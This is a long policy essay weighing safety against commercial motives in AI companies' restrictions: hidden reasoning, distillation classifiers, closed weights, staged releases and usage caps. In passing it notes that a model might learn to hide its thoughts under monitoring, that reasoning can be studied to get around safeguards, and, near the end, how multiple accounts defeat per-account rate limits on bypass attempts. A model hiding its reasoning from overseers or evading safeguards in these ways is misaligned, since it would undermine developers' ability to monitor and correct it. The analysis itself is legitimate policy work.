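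In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other developers from training on reasoning it had paid to create. He builds software on language models and was unhappy with the decision. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, confirmed this reading four months later in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), Weil wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that advanced users wanted to see it and OpenAI would look for a balance.

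Hiding the reasoning can't be a way to save compute. The model has to write its reasoning whether or not anyone reads it, and summarizing it takes extra compute. Anthropic, which later adopted summaries too, charges customers for every token of the original reasoning, including those they never see. This is close to a pure case of the equal-cost test, so the serious explanations left are the monitoring argument and the fear of copying.

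### After DeepSeek

R1 showed users its full chain of thought, and anyone could download its weights. In the same Reddit session, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach to open source was not the company's highest priority. Business Today (2025) included these qualifications, but many people left them out when they repeated the line.

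Within a week OpenAI was showing more of the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest small model. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, connected the change to DeepSeek's release. Users now saw a fuller summary, but the raw text stayed hidden. OpenAI's explanation had also changed, and it was weaker than the one Weil had given only days earlier. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said that the raw reasoning "remains hidden as it's hard to understand". That may well be true, but it cannot be the main reason, since a company could publish confusing text with a warning.

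The timing suggests that competition determined how much reasoning OpenAI showed. Showing it had not become any safer between September and February, but customers now had an alternative that showed its reasoning in full.

Other developers then moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025 Anthropic made the reasoning of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible to users as a research preview. Among the safety concerns it listed in the announcement was that people might study the reasoning to find better ways round the model's safeguards. More speculatively, it said, a model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that others would read them. Anthropic said it would reconsider the decision for future models, and with the Claude 4 models later that year it switched to summaries. It wrote in its documentation that these kept the benefits of the reasoning "while preventing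 misuse".

Anthropic had published its concerns before it restricted anything, so it did not invent them afterwards as an excuse. But "misuse" covers both a criminal who reads the reasoning to get around a safeguard and a competitor who copies it to train a model, and both call for the same restriction.

Google also removed the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its customers complained at once. According to VentureBeat, developers had used the text to find where the model went wrong, and one said he could no longer diagnose problems accurately. Google conceded in the forum thread *Massive Regression* that the developers had a good case. It promised better summaries and said that raw reasoning might one day become a critical requirement for all AI systems, because people will need to trace what increasingly complex models do.

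### Distillation as a safety problem

By 2026, American developers were describing distillation as a danger to the public as well as to themselves. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a safeguard classifier for distillation requests, which it listed beside the classifiers for cyberattacks and biology.

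Anthropic's safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer might spend months training a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and add classifiers and staff to watch for attempts. A rival that trains on the model's outputs gets some of its skill in biology but not the classifiers or staff, and may not train its own model to refuse. If the rival then publishes its weights, anyone can download the copy and nobody can withdraw it. On this view, the other safeguards protect only the original model, so the developer also needs a distillation classifier, which Shevlane would call a reproduction control.

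The argument is sound, but how much secrecy it justifies depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge passes to the copy and how soon the rival would have reached the same capability alone. Outsiders can't easily check either. A rival that collects solutions to mathematics problems will mostly get better at mathematics, and perhaps at reasoning in general. With GPT-2, secrecy achieved little more than a delay of four to seven months.

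On the commercial reading, Anthropic is protecting an expensive product from companies that would sell something similar for less. The three classifiers also block different kinds of content. An answer about making a pathogen more infectious is dangerous whoever reads it, whereas a step-by-step solution to a geometry problem is harmless by itself and becomes objectionable only when a competitor collects a million such solutions. A developer that cared only about safety might let a careful rival learn from its model if the rival kept equivalent safeguards, and concentrate on blocking fields where copied skill could kill people, while one that cared only about sales would block every competitor in every subject. A classifier that stops distillation in general fits the commercial motive better, but it might also be the only practical design, because a company that opens thousands of accounts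 under false names is unlikely to describe its safeguards honestly.

Anthropic's later API rules show how closely the reasons for restricting access are mixed. The API returns a model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". Anthropic says on its help pages that it enforced one rule about these blocks on new accounts first, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, and that the rule covers all API accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Another rule restricts each block to the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic cites privacy for this rule, because a block may contain private information that a customer sharing a transcript can't see. This is a good reason, but the rule also makes it harder to pool reasoning collected through many unconnected accounts.

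### Meta's changes of course

Unlike most of the companies discussed here, Meta did not sell access to its models, and for years it argued for open weights. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sold access. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, and he expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it a standard. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

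Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, with closed weights. In August it released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times (2026).

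Zuckerberg's 2024 argument makes it hard to read Meta's later change as a safety decision alone. He had said that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them, so a change in its business plans would have been enough to end the policy. The pair of Muse models does not settle the question either, because a company would tend to keep its strongest model closed whether it feared misuse or competition.

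OpenAI moved toward openness for a while, for similarly ambiguous reasons. In spring 2025 it announced plans for an open-weight model. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that value was shifting from models to the applications built with them, and that open weights would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI also had less to lose by publishing a model once DeepSeek had given away a strong one.

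### What closed weights preserve, whatever the motive

A defender of closed weights can accept all of this and still argue that the motive doesn't matter. A company that keeps its weights private to make money can still watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once and shut the model down. Meta permanently lost those options when its first LLaMA model leaked in early 2023. On this view, the commercial motive is welcome because it gives companies a financial reason to keep a model under control when concern for the public might not be enough.

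This argument is largely right about weights, and it is the best one in the developers' favour, but it covers only part of what they have kept private. OpenAI can monitor its customers equally well whether or not it publishes GPT-4's size or describes its training data, so keeping those details secret needs a separate justification. Hidden reasoning is a harder case. If publishing the reasoning would lead a company to train it to look presentable, then hiding it preserves a useful way of monitoring the model. But then only the developer can read the reasoning, and a customer whose software agent behaves strangely has to rely on a summary.

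A company that can withdraw a model may still be unwilling to do so. In 2020, when the API was a small part of its work, OpenAI reviewed each GPT-3 application before it went live. The more a company earns from a model, the more it loses by shutting it down, so the revenue that gives it a reason to keep the weights closed also makes it reluctant to withdraw the model. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent in 2023 that OpenAI had good reasons for sharing less about GPT-4, but that individual companies shouldn't be making such decisions. She wanted agreed rules, with independent third parties scrutinising the risks.

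A company that sells access to its model will keep the weights private as long as they are worth more to it private than public, which may be longer than it would keep a promise about safety. But the value of keeping them private depends on what competitors give away. Once a rival openly releases a model of similar strength, both the commercial and the safety reasons for withholding the weights are likely to stop applying.

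## Image generators and chatbots held back until a rival released one, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and early 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each opened a model to the public after a competitor had released something similar. That order suggests competition ended the restrictions, whatever the original reasons for them. The dates support this explanation better for Google than for the other two.

### DALL-E 2's waitlist

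On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, including a photorealistic one of a corgi on a beach (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). In February, 23 outside researchers had looked for flaws in it at OpenAI's invitation. One of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people then had access, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and none could use the images commercially.

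| Date (2022) | OpenAI's step | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Preview for a small trusted group | |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 new users a week | Google announces Imagen on 23 May but withholds it |
| 20 July | Paid beta, with 1 million invitations | Midjourney opens to the public in mid-July |
| September | Users may upload and edit realistic faces | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion on 22 August |
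| 28 September | End of the waitlist | |

OpenAI's July 2022 expansion of access to DALL-E 2, before Stable Diffusion was released, was a larger change than the later end of the waitlist. At the rate it was admitting people in May, OpenAI would have needed about 19 years to reach a million, but in July it planned to invite that many within weeks. By the time it dropped the waitlist, 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E 2. VentureBeat mentioned the end of the waitlist alongside the releases of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and the timing, five weeks after Stable Diffusion, does suggest that competition played a part.

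The July expansion also fitted an earlier plan. In May, Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it grew more confident in its safety system, and The Decoder already expected a larger rollout that summer. Stable Diffusion can't explain the expansion, though Midjourney may have influenced which week it happened.

OpenAI wrote that safety improvements had helped it gain the confidence to invite more users to DALL·E. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists more accurate content filters, a block on uploads of realistic faces, and measures against making likenesses of public figures. Two days earlier, the company had introduced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that do not specify race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with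 the technique than without it.

There was little published evidence on misuse. In May, Jang reported that OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. The Decoder calculated that this meant 450 violations among three million images, but the rate didn't cover images that users kept to themselves. OpenAI had also picked most of these early users by hand, so their low rate was weak evidence of how a million strangers would use the system. When OpenAI ended the waitlist in September, it again credited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, but *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives no figures for either.

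OpenAI had another reason to go slowly, which it did not mention in its posts of May, July and September. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR report, describes officials worrying that the servers would "melt down" if too many people used DALL-E 2 at once. A cap of 50 images a day eased the load during the preview. In July OpenAI began charging $15 for 115 prompts beyond a monthly free allowance, or about 13 cents each, so new users could help pay for the servers.

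Competition had also influenced OpenAI before any of these rivals launched. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were excited to release DALL-E 2 "because they were seeing that others were catching up". The timing test can miss this kind of pressure, because a company that expects a rival's launch may release its own model first.

The rules on faces are better evidence that competition loosened the restrictions. The outside testers had recommended that OpenAI stop users from generating or uploading photorealistic faces, according to the Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company declined because it couldn't learn to offer the feature safely if it removed it. Instead, OpenAI asked early users not to share such images, a rule it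 lifted in June. It still rejected uploads of realistic faces in July but accepted them in September, about a month after Stable Diffusion's release.

OpenAI again attributed the change to a better safety system, while Verdict connected it with competition from services that had fewer restrictions. The Washington Post's reporter uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, which OpenAI's rules should have blocked. She also obtained a realistic picture of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. The safeguards had probably improved since April but were still unreliable, so they do not explain the timing of the change very well.

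### What a rival's release changes

Even if Stable Diffusion did determine the September dates, OpenAI's worries in April could have been sincere, because a rival's release lowers the marginal risk of releasing a model. The marginal risk is the harm to expect from people using the model, excluding harm they could do just as well with a rival's. A developer should wait as long as this risk exceeds the benefits of release, and a rival's release can bring the risk below that level.

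For example, suppose a developer puts the misuse risk of its model, *m*, at 100 and the value of releasing it, *v*, at 30. With no rival on the market, the share of misuse that a rival's model could serve, *s*, is zero, and the developer waits. If a rival then publishes a model that serves for 80% of the misuse, the marginal risk falls to 20, which is less than *v*, and the developer releases its own. It still puts *m* at 100 and may be as worried about the technology as before.

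Anyone with a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory could run Stable Diffusion at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier included by default, but users could adjust its settings, and nobody could stop them from removing it. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, told the Washington Post that restrictions like OpenAI's reflected a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Within weeks, users had made violent and degrading images of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. OpenAI could close the account of someone who made such images with DALL-E 2, but that person could now use Stable Diffusion instead.

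Midjourney's launch changed the risk less than Stable Diffusion's. Midjourney was a hosted service with its own moderators, and it was better at painterly images than realistic ones, where DALL-E 2 was stronger, so it offered little to someone who wanted to fake a news photograph. A developer that cared about marginal risk would therefore have kept its limits on realistic faces after Midjourney's launch and relaxed them after Stable Diffusion's, roughly as OpenAI did with uploads. But a developer that cared only about customers would also have had reason to relax them then, because users disliked the rules and now had a free alternative. OpenAI did not use the marginal-risk argument to explain the change, although it would have been a better defence than the one it gave.

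The argument has a weakness even when a developer makes it sincerely. Each release raises *s* for the next company, so several companies can each reasonably release a model that all of them would have preferred to withhold. In practice, the least cautious company capable of building such a model determines when the others release theirs. A second release can also add harm, because a polished website reaches people who would never install a model on their own computer.

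### Google's Imagen, LaMDA and Bard

Google announced its image generator, Imagen, on 23 May 2022. Google Research decided not to release the code or a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse, and said it would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the dangers of unrestricted access. Google also worried about bias, because Imagen relied on a language model trained on unfiltered text from the web. 9to5Google (2022) quotes the company's warning that Imagen might have "encoded harmful stereotypes and representations".

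Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it depicted professions. The Decoder pointed out that DALL-E 2 had the same problems and that OpenAI was slowly rolling it out anyway. Since the two companies had found similar flaws but made different decisions, the flaws alone can't explain why Google held Imagen back.

Google was similarly cautious with LaMDA, a chatbot it had announced in 2021 and let outsiders try only in narrow demonstrations. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, answered that giving people wrong information carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer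 If It Moves Too Fast* relays these remarks from CNBC.

On 5 December James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, had spoken publicly of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). Google's leaders gave their own staff a more commercial reason. The two reasons are compatible, because a wrong answer both misleads the user and embarrasses the company.

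Google, as an established search business, had several reasons to wait that a start-up lacked. People used Google because they trusted its results. Search advertising also brought in about $162 billion of its parent company Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results. The answer also costs more to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google would therefore have had more to lose than OpenAI by going first, even if both companies had judged the dangers identically.

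ChatGPT weakened these reasons, because people might now leave Google's search engine whether or not Google offered its own chatbot. At the same staff meeting, chief executive Sundar Pichai called 2023 a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search, according to Slashdot. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to a waitlist in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Pichai wrote that Bard would start with a smaller version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so could serve more people.

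Dean's warning soon looked sensible, when an advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Google called Bard an experiment and kept it on a separate site from search, as one would expect of a company protecting its main product.

The argument that a release adds little risk once a rival's product is available is weaker for Google than for OpenAI. A forger can switch from one image generator to another, but ChatGPT's release did not make Bard more accurate or less biased. Google could correctly reply that some of Bard's users would otherwise have asked ChatGPT and been misled there, but that doesn't apply to the rest.

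Google's treatment of Imagen makes the commercial explanation more convincing. At the end of September 2022, Google was still withholding Imagen from the public, although Stable Diffusion had given people who wanted to make fakes a good alternative five weeks earlier. Yet it announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Concern about misuse does not easily explain the difference, whereas a popular chatbot threatened Google's search revenue in a way that an image generator did not. Google may well have been sincere about bias in Imagen and errors in LaMDA, but it became willing to accept the errors when waiting began to endanger its main business.

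### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. It launched Claude publicly on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

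Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said in interviews that he feared an early release would set off a race between developers. Competitors might have seen what Claude could do and responded by spending more and testing less. OpenAI recognised the same danger with DALL-E 2, and wrote in its account of the risks, quoted by Vox, that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment". In a paper Vox also quotes, Anthropic's researchers wrote that developers had strong economic incentives to build large models and strong "prestige incentives to announce them". Anthropic was therefore thinking about the problem well before ChatGPT came out.

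The timing of Claude's release doesn't show whether Anthropic had held it back for fear of starting a race. A company with that fear could be expected to release Claude after ChatGPT, because withholding it could no longer prevent a race. But a company that simply wanted a share of a new market would also have launched in early 2023.

What Anthropic gave up by holding back its chatbot is better evidence of its motive, but not as strong as it first appears. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and Anthropic might have attracted some of them first. But nobody knew this in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI, which introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, did not expect it to become so popular. A sacrifice is evidence of motive only to the extent that the company expected it, and Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did.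 Anthropic was also small and might not have had enough chips to serve a large public.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic and its leaders, and a reputation for restraint helps the company recruit staff and win customers. Outsiders can't easily check how good Claude was in mid-2022, or whether it was ready to sell. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected the decision to hold Claude back was right, but that it wasn't clear-cut. If the aim was to avoid starting a race, Anthropic delayed one by a few months at most, because OpenAI then released ChatGPT.

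## Message caps and weekly limits: rationing scarce computing power

By the end of 2023 anyone could sign up for ChatGPT or Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic still limited how much each customer could use them. The companies had described waitlists and closed weights as safety measures, but they usually told subscribers that the caps were there because computing power was short or had to be shared fairly. Their explanations for API limits were more mixed.

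### Why a flat subscription invites a cap

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, repeating a very large calculation for each token, and it also has to process everything the user sends. Every answer therefore occupies chips that could be serving someone else. A long conversation occupies them for longer than its length suggests, because the model keeps no memory between messages and the software has to resend the whole conversation each time. If every turn adds *t* tokens, the model processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. After fifty turns of 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.55 million. Coding agents reach such totals quickly, because each file they open and each test they run adds another turn.

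Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at a list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a programmer on the $200-a-month Max plan sends the model 20 million tokens in a month and gets 4 million back. At list price, the input and output would cost $200 each, so the programmer has used $400 worth of tokens for half that amount.

The list price of those tokens, though, includes a margin that outsiders don't know. If serving the model costs a fraction *k* of the list price, the programmer's usage costs Anthropic $400 × *k*, and the subscription loses money only if *k* is above one half (leaving aside research, staff and other expenses).

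Even the list-price figure depends heavily on how the software works. Developers can store text that the model has already processed, which makes it much cheaper to read again. Anthropic later cut its prices, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists them per million tokens as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for input read from the store. The programmer's month then comes to $320 if all the input is new, but about $180 if 90% of it comes from the store, not counting any charge for storing it. The same work can therefore cost more or less than the subscription.

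A flat fee makes each extra message free to the subscriber, so the people who use the model most have the most reason to sign up. A company with 100 subscribers who each pay $200 a month would collect $20,000. If 90 of them cost $50 each to serve and the other ten cost $1,500 each, the company would spend $19,500. A cap that kept each subscriber's cost to $400 or less would reduce that to $8,500 without affecting the 90 lighter users.

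Caps also help developers manage a shortage of chips that they can't quickly buy their way out of. A developer has a fixed number of chips in any given week, and capacity left unused overnight can't be saved for busier hours. If a company turns away customers who are ready to pay to exceed the cap, it has probably run out of chips. If it sells more to anyone who asks, the cap may be a way to manage revenue. This test is rough, because a company that is short of chips can also ration them by charging a high price.

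### OpenAI: GPT-4 messages and melting GPUs

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a message cap for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it would adjust the cap to demand and system performance, and that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Developers who wanted the API had to join a waitlist, from which OpenAI admitted them gradually "to balance capacity with demand". The post also described safety testing by more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI said that methods such as monitoring for abuse had to make up for the weaknesses of its safety training, but it did not present the cap as one of those methods.

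One subscriber complained in *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the GPT-4 cap had fallen from 100 messages to 25. OpenAI told users who reached the cap that it was adjusting the limits "to give every Plus user a chance to try the model" and was considering a new subscription level for people who needed more, according to a copy of the notice in *I just got usage capped on GPT-4 after 20 messages*.

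Some subscribers offered to pay for a higher limit. Someone replying for OpenAI in another forum thread, *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, acknowledged those offers without accepting them, and said the cap of 40 messages every three hours was "mainly a factor of compute scarcity".

On 14 November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new Plus subscribers. It had introduced custom versions of ChatGPT at a developer conference the week before, and Altman wrote that the surge in usage "has exceeded our capacity", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). A company that gives up revenue by refusing new customers at its advertised price is very likely short of chips, and OpenAI did not present the pause as a safety measure.

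OpenAI again announced limits in March 2025, when a new image generator in ChatGPT became popular for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote, referring to the processors that run the model. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised temporary rate limits while OpenAI made the system more efficient, and said free users would get three images a day. On 1 April he warned that "capacity challenges" would delay new releases and asked anyone with 100,000 GPUs to spare to call him, according to NE Herald (2025).

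The Ghibli pictures had also revived an argument about copyright, but this probably wasn't the reason for the cap. The daily limit applied to images of any style, and a block on imitations of the studio's films would have done far more to protect OpenAI from a lawsuit by the studio.

### Anthropic: weekly limits, peak hours and the SpaceX deal

In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to the five-hour usage limits its subscribers already had. It said that some customers were running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and that others were sharing accounts or reselling access against its rules. It expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Reselling is also a safety concern, because Anthropic can't tell who is using a resold account. Weekly limits make reselling less worthwhile, but they don't help Anthropic identify those users.

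In late March 2026 Anthropic tightened the limits for Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours, according to *Anthropic Strikes Surprise SpaceX Deal, Doubles Claude Code Access for Subscribers*. The company was growing fast, with annualised revenue rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* attributes both the five-hour and the peak-hour limits to the need to avoid overwhelming the servers. It puts the recent availability of Anthropic's core services at about 99.1%, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year. The usual industry target allows five minutes a year. A limit that applies only at busy hours fits this explanation much better than a safety motive, since a spammer could run a script overnight.

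Anthropic eased the limits on 6 May 2026, when it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It expected to gain more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. In Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, three changes took effect at once:

- Claude Code's five-hour limits doubled for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans;
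- the peak-hour reduction ended for Pro and Max;
- API limits for the Claude Opus models rose considerably.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that Amodei told a developer conference the deal with SpaceX was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers. The announcement also listed larger agreements that would take longer to help. Amazon was to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic had also arranged for $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and planned to invest $50 billion in American data centres with Fluidstack.

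Anthropic said it raised the limits because it had more chips, and it mentioned no new safeguard, which is about as clear a result as the timing test can give. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, noted that some sceptics also blamed the shortage for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed purely to safety.

### Fable 5 in and out of subscriptions

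Anthropic continued to ration access after the SpaceX deal. When it launched Fable 5 a month later, it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it based access on how customers paid. Those who paid by the token had access from the first day, with no end date. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, then would have to buy usage credits, which Anthropic charges by the token. It promised to put Fable 5 back into subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so".

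That timetable did not last. Anthropic suspended access to the model in June and restored it on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier and a usage limit (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). The classifier dealt with dangerous requests, while the usage limit let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, regardless of what they asked. Anthropic later moved the end of this offer from 7 July to 12 July, and then to 19 July (Noqta, 2026).

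Anthropic finally dropped its plan to remove the model and, from 20 July, made Fable 5 a permanent part of the Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the weekly limit. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. A temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits ended at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* puts the resulting cut at 33%. For a subscriber with a normal weekly limit of 100 units, the maximum for Fable 5 fell from 75 units to 50.

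Anthropic said throughout that it was trying to match access to capacity. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Android Authority, 2026) reports the company's explanation that interest in the model had been higher than expected. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, accepted that worries about compute had shaped the original plan, but argued that competition had made it unsustainable. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar strength, and he asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also considered competition the likely reason for the change, and added that Chinese developers were pushing down the price of weaker models.

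Both explanations are probably right. Anthropic still seems to have been short of chips in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* cites a Reuters report that it was negotiating to lease computing capacity from Meta for up to two years, in a deal worth perhaps $10 billion. But Anthropic still had to decide how to divide its limited chips among subscribers, customers who paid by the token, and the training of new models. At first it gave the firmer promise to customers who paid by the token, who brought in more money the more they used. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was out, Anthropic risked losing subscribers if it left them without Fable 5. Willison wondered whether the company would now have to cut back on training.

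The current terms follow the same logic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the more expensive plans include Fable, which uses up the weekly limit faster than other models, while Pro subscribers need credits to use it. Socialmag's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic let eligible Pro subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5.2 during its launch week. Anthropic probably would not have lifted the restriction for a promotion if its purpose were to prevent misuse by Pro subscribers.

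### Where the documentation mentions abuse

OpenAI and Anthropic list abuse among the reasons for their API limits. OpenAI's developer page *Rate limits* puts protection against "abuse or misuse" first, followed by fair access and server load. But its only example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Preventing this protects OpenAI's service and its other customers from disruption, and has little to do with whether the model could help someone harm the public.

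OpenAI comes closer to that concern in its advice to businesses that build products on its models. It suggests that they cap each user's usage to guard against "automated and high-volume misuse", and that they stop or review anyone who exceeds the cap. It also recommends considering whether to offer bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers. These precautions are reasonable, but OpenAI leaves it to the businesses to apply them.

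According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company sets its API limits "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". It also wants to share resources fairly and keep customers from accidentally overspending. New organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Fraud, such as opening accounts with stolen credit cards, mainly threatens Anthropic itself, whereas abuse could include harm to others.

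OpenAI and Anthropic both give established customers much higher limits. OpenAI raises limits automatically as a customer spends more. A customer that has paid $5 can use $100 worth of the API a month, and one that has paid $1,000 can use $200,000 worth. Anthropic's standard tiers take account of a customer's usage history and standing, and their limits span a similar range.

| Anthropic tier | Monthly spending cap | Fable 5 and 5.1, output tokens per minute | Opus 5.5, output tokens per minute |
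|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |

Fable's lower limits could reflect either danger or expense, because it is both more capable than Opus and more expensive to use. But Anthropic gives its small, cheap Haiku 5.5 the same limits as Opus 5.5, so it does not seem to match limits closely to either danger or expense. The customer's tier affects the limits more than the choice of model does. Moving from Start to Scale multiplies the Fable limit by eight.

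Some of the rules make sense only as traffic control. Anthropic refills each customer's allowance continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. This prevents sudden bursts, but a customer who spaces out the requests can still send 60 a minute. OpenAI sometimes rejects requests from customers whose traffic has grown too quickly, even when they are within their limits. It advises customers sending more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Large customers who keep running into this problem can buy more predictable capacity.

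The events of May 2026 also suggest that, of Anthropic's two stated purposes for its API limits, managing scarce computing power mattered more than preventing misuse. The company raised the limits for Opus because it had found more chips, and a new data centre would have been no reason to raise limits set mainly to prevent misuse.

### When a rate limit reduces risk

Usage caps work best against harms that require many outputs. A 40-message cap still lets someone ask for a single dangerous answer many times, but it hinders anyone trying to flood a website with fake reviews or copy a model by distillation. For example, a rival that wants a million solutions of 2,000 tokens each from Fable 5 needs two billion tokens, which cost $100,000 at the list price for output. The Start tier has a monthly cap of $500, so the rival would need 200 such accounts to finish within a month, though each could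 use up its allowance in under two hours. A single Scale tier account could do it in about 42 hours within its spending cap. The limit therefore obstructs a rival that has to begin with small accounts much more than one that is already a large customer.

Rate limits can also slow down people who repeatedly try to get around a safeguard. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, an account can make *r* attempts a day, and the developer takes *T* days to notice and close the account. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds before then is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*). If one attempt in 1,000 works and the developer needs two days, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts a day has about an 86% chance of success. At 50 attempts a day, the chance falls to about 10%.

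This works only if someone is watching for attacks, because without detection *T* has no end and the attacker eventually succeeds. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers. It hoped that any remaining ways to bypass them would be "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to catch them before people used them at scale. Anthropic was not discussing rate limits there, but a rate limit can also give a developer time to detect an attack.

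An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Twenty accounts with 50 attempts a day each allow 1,000 attempts a day in total, which raises the chance of success back to 86%. A limit meant for security would therefore have to apply to a person or organisation across all their accounts, which requires some identity check.

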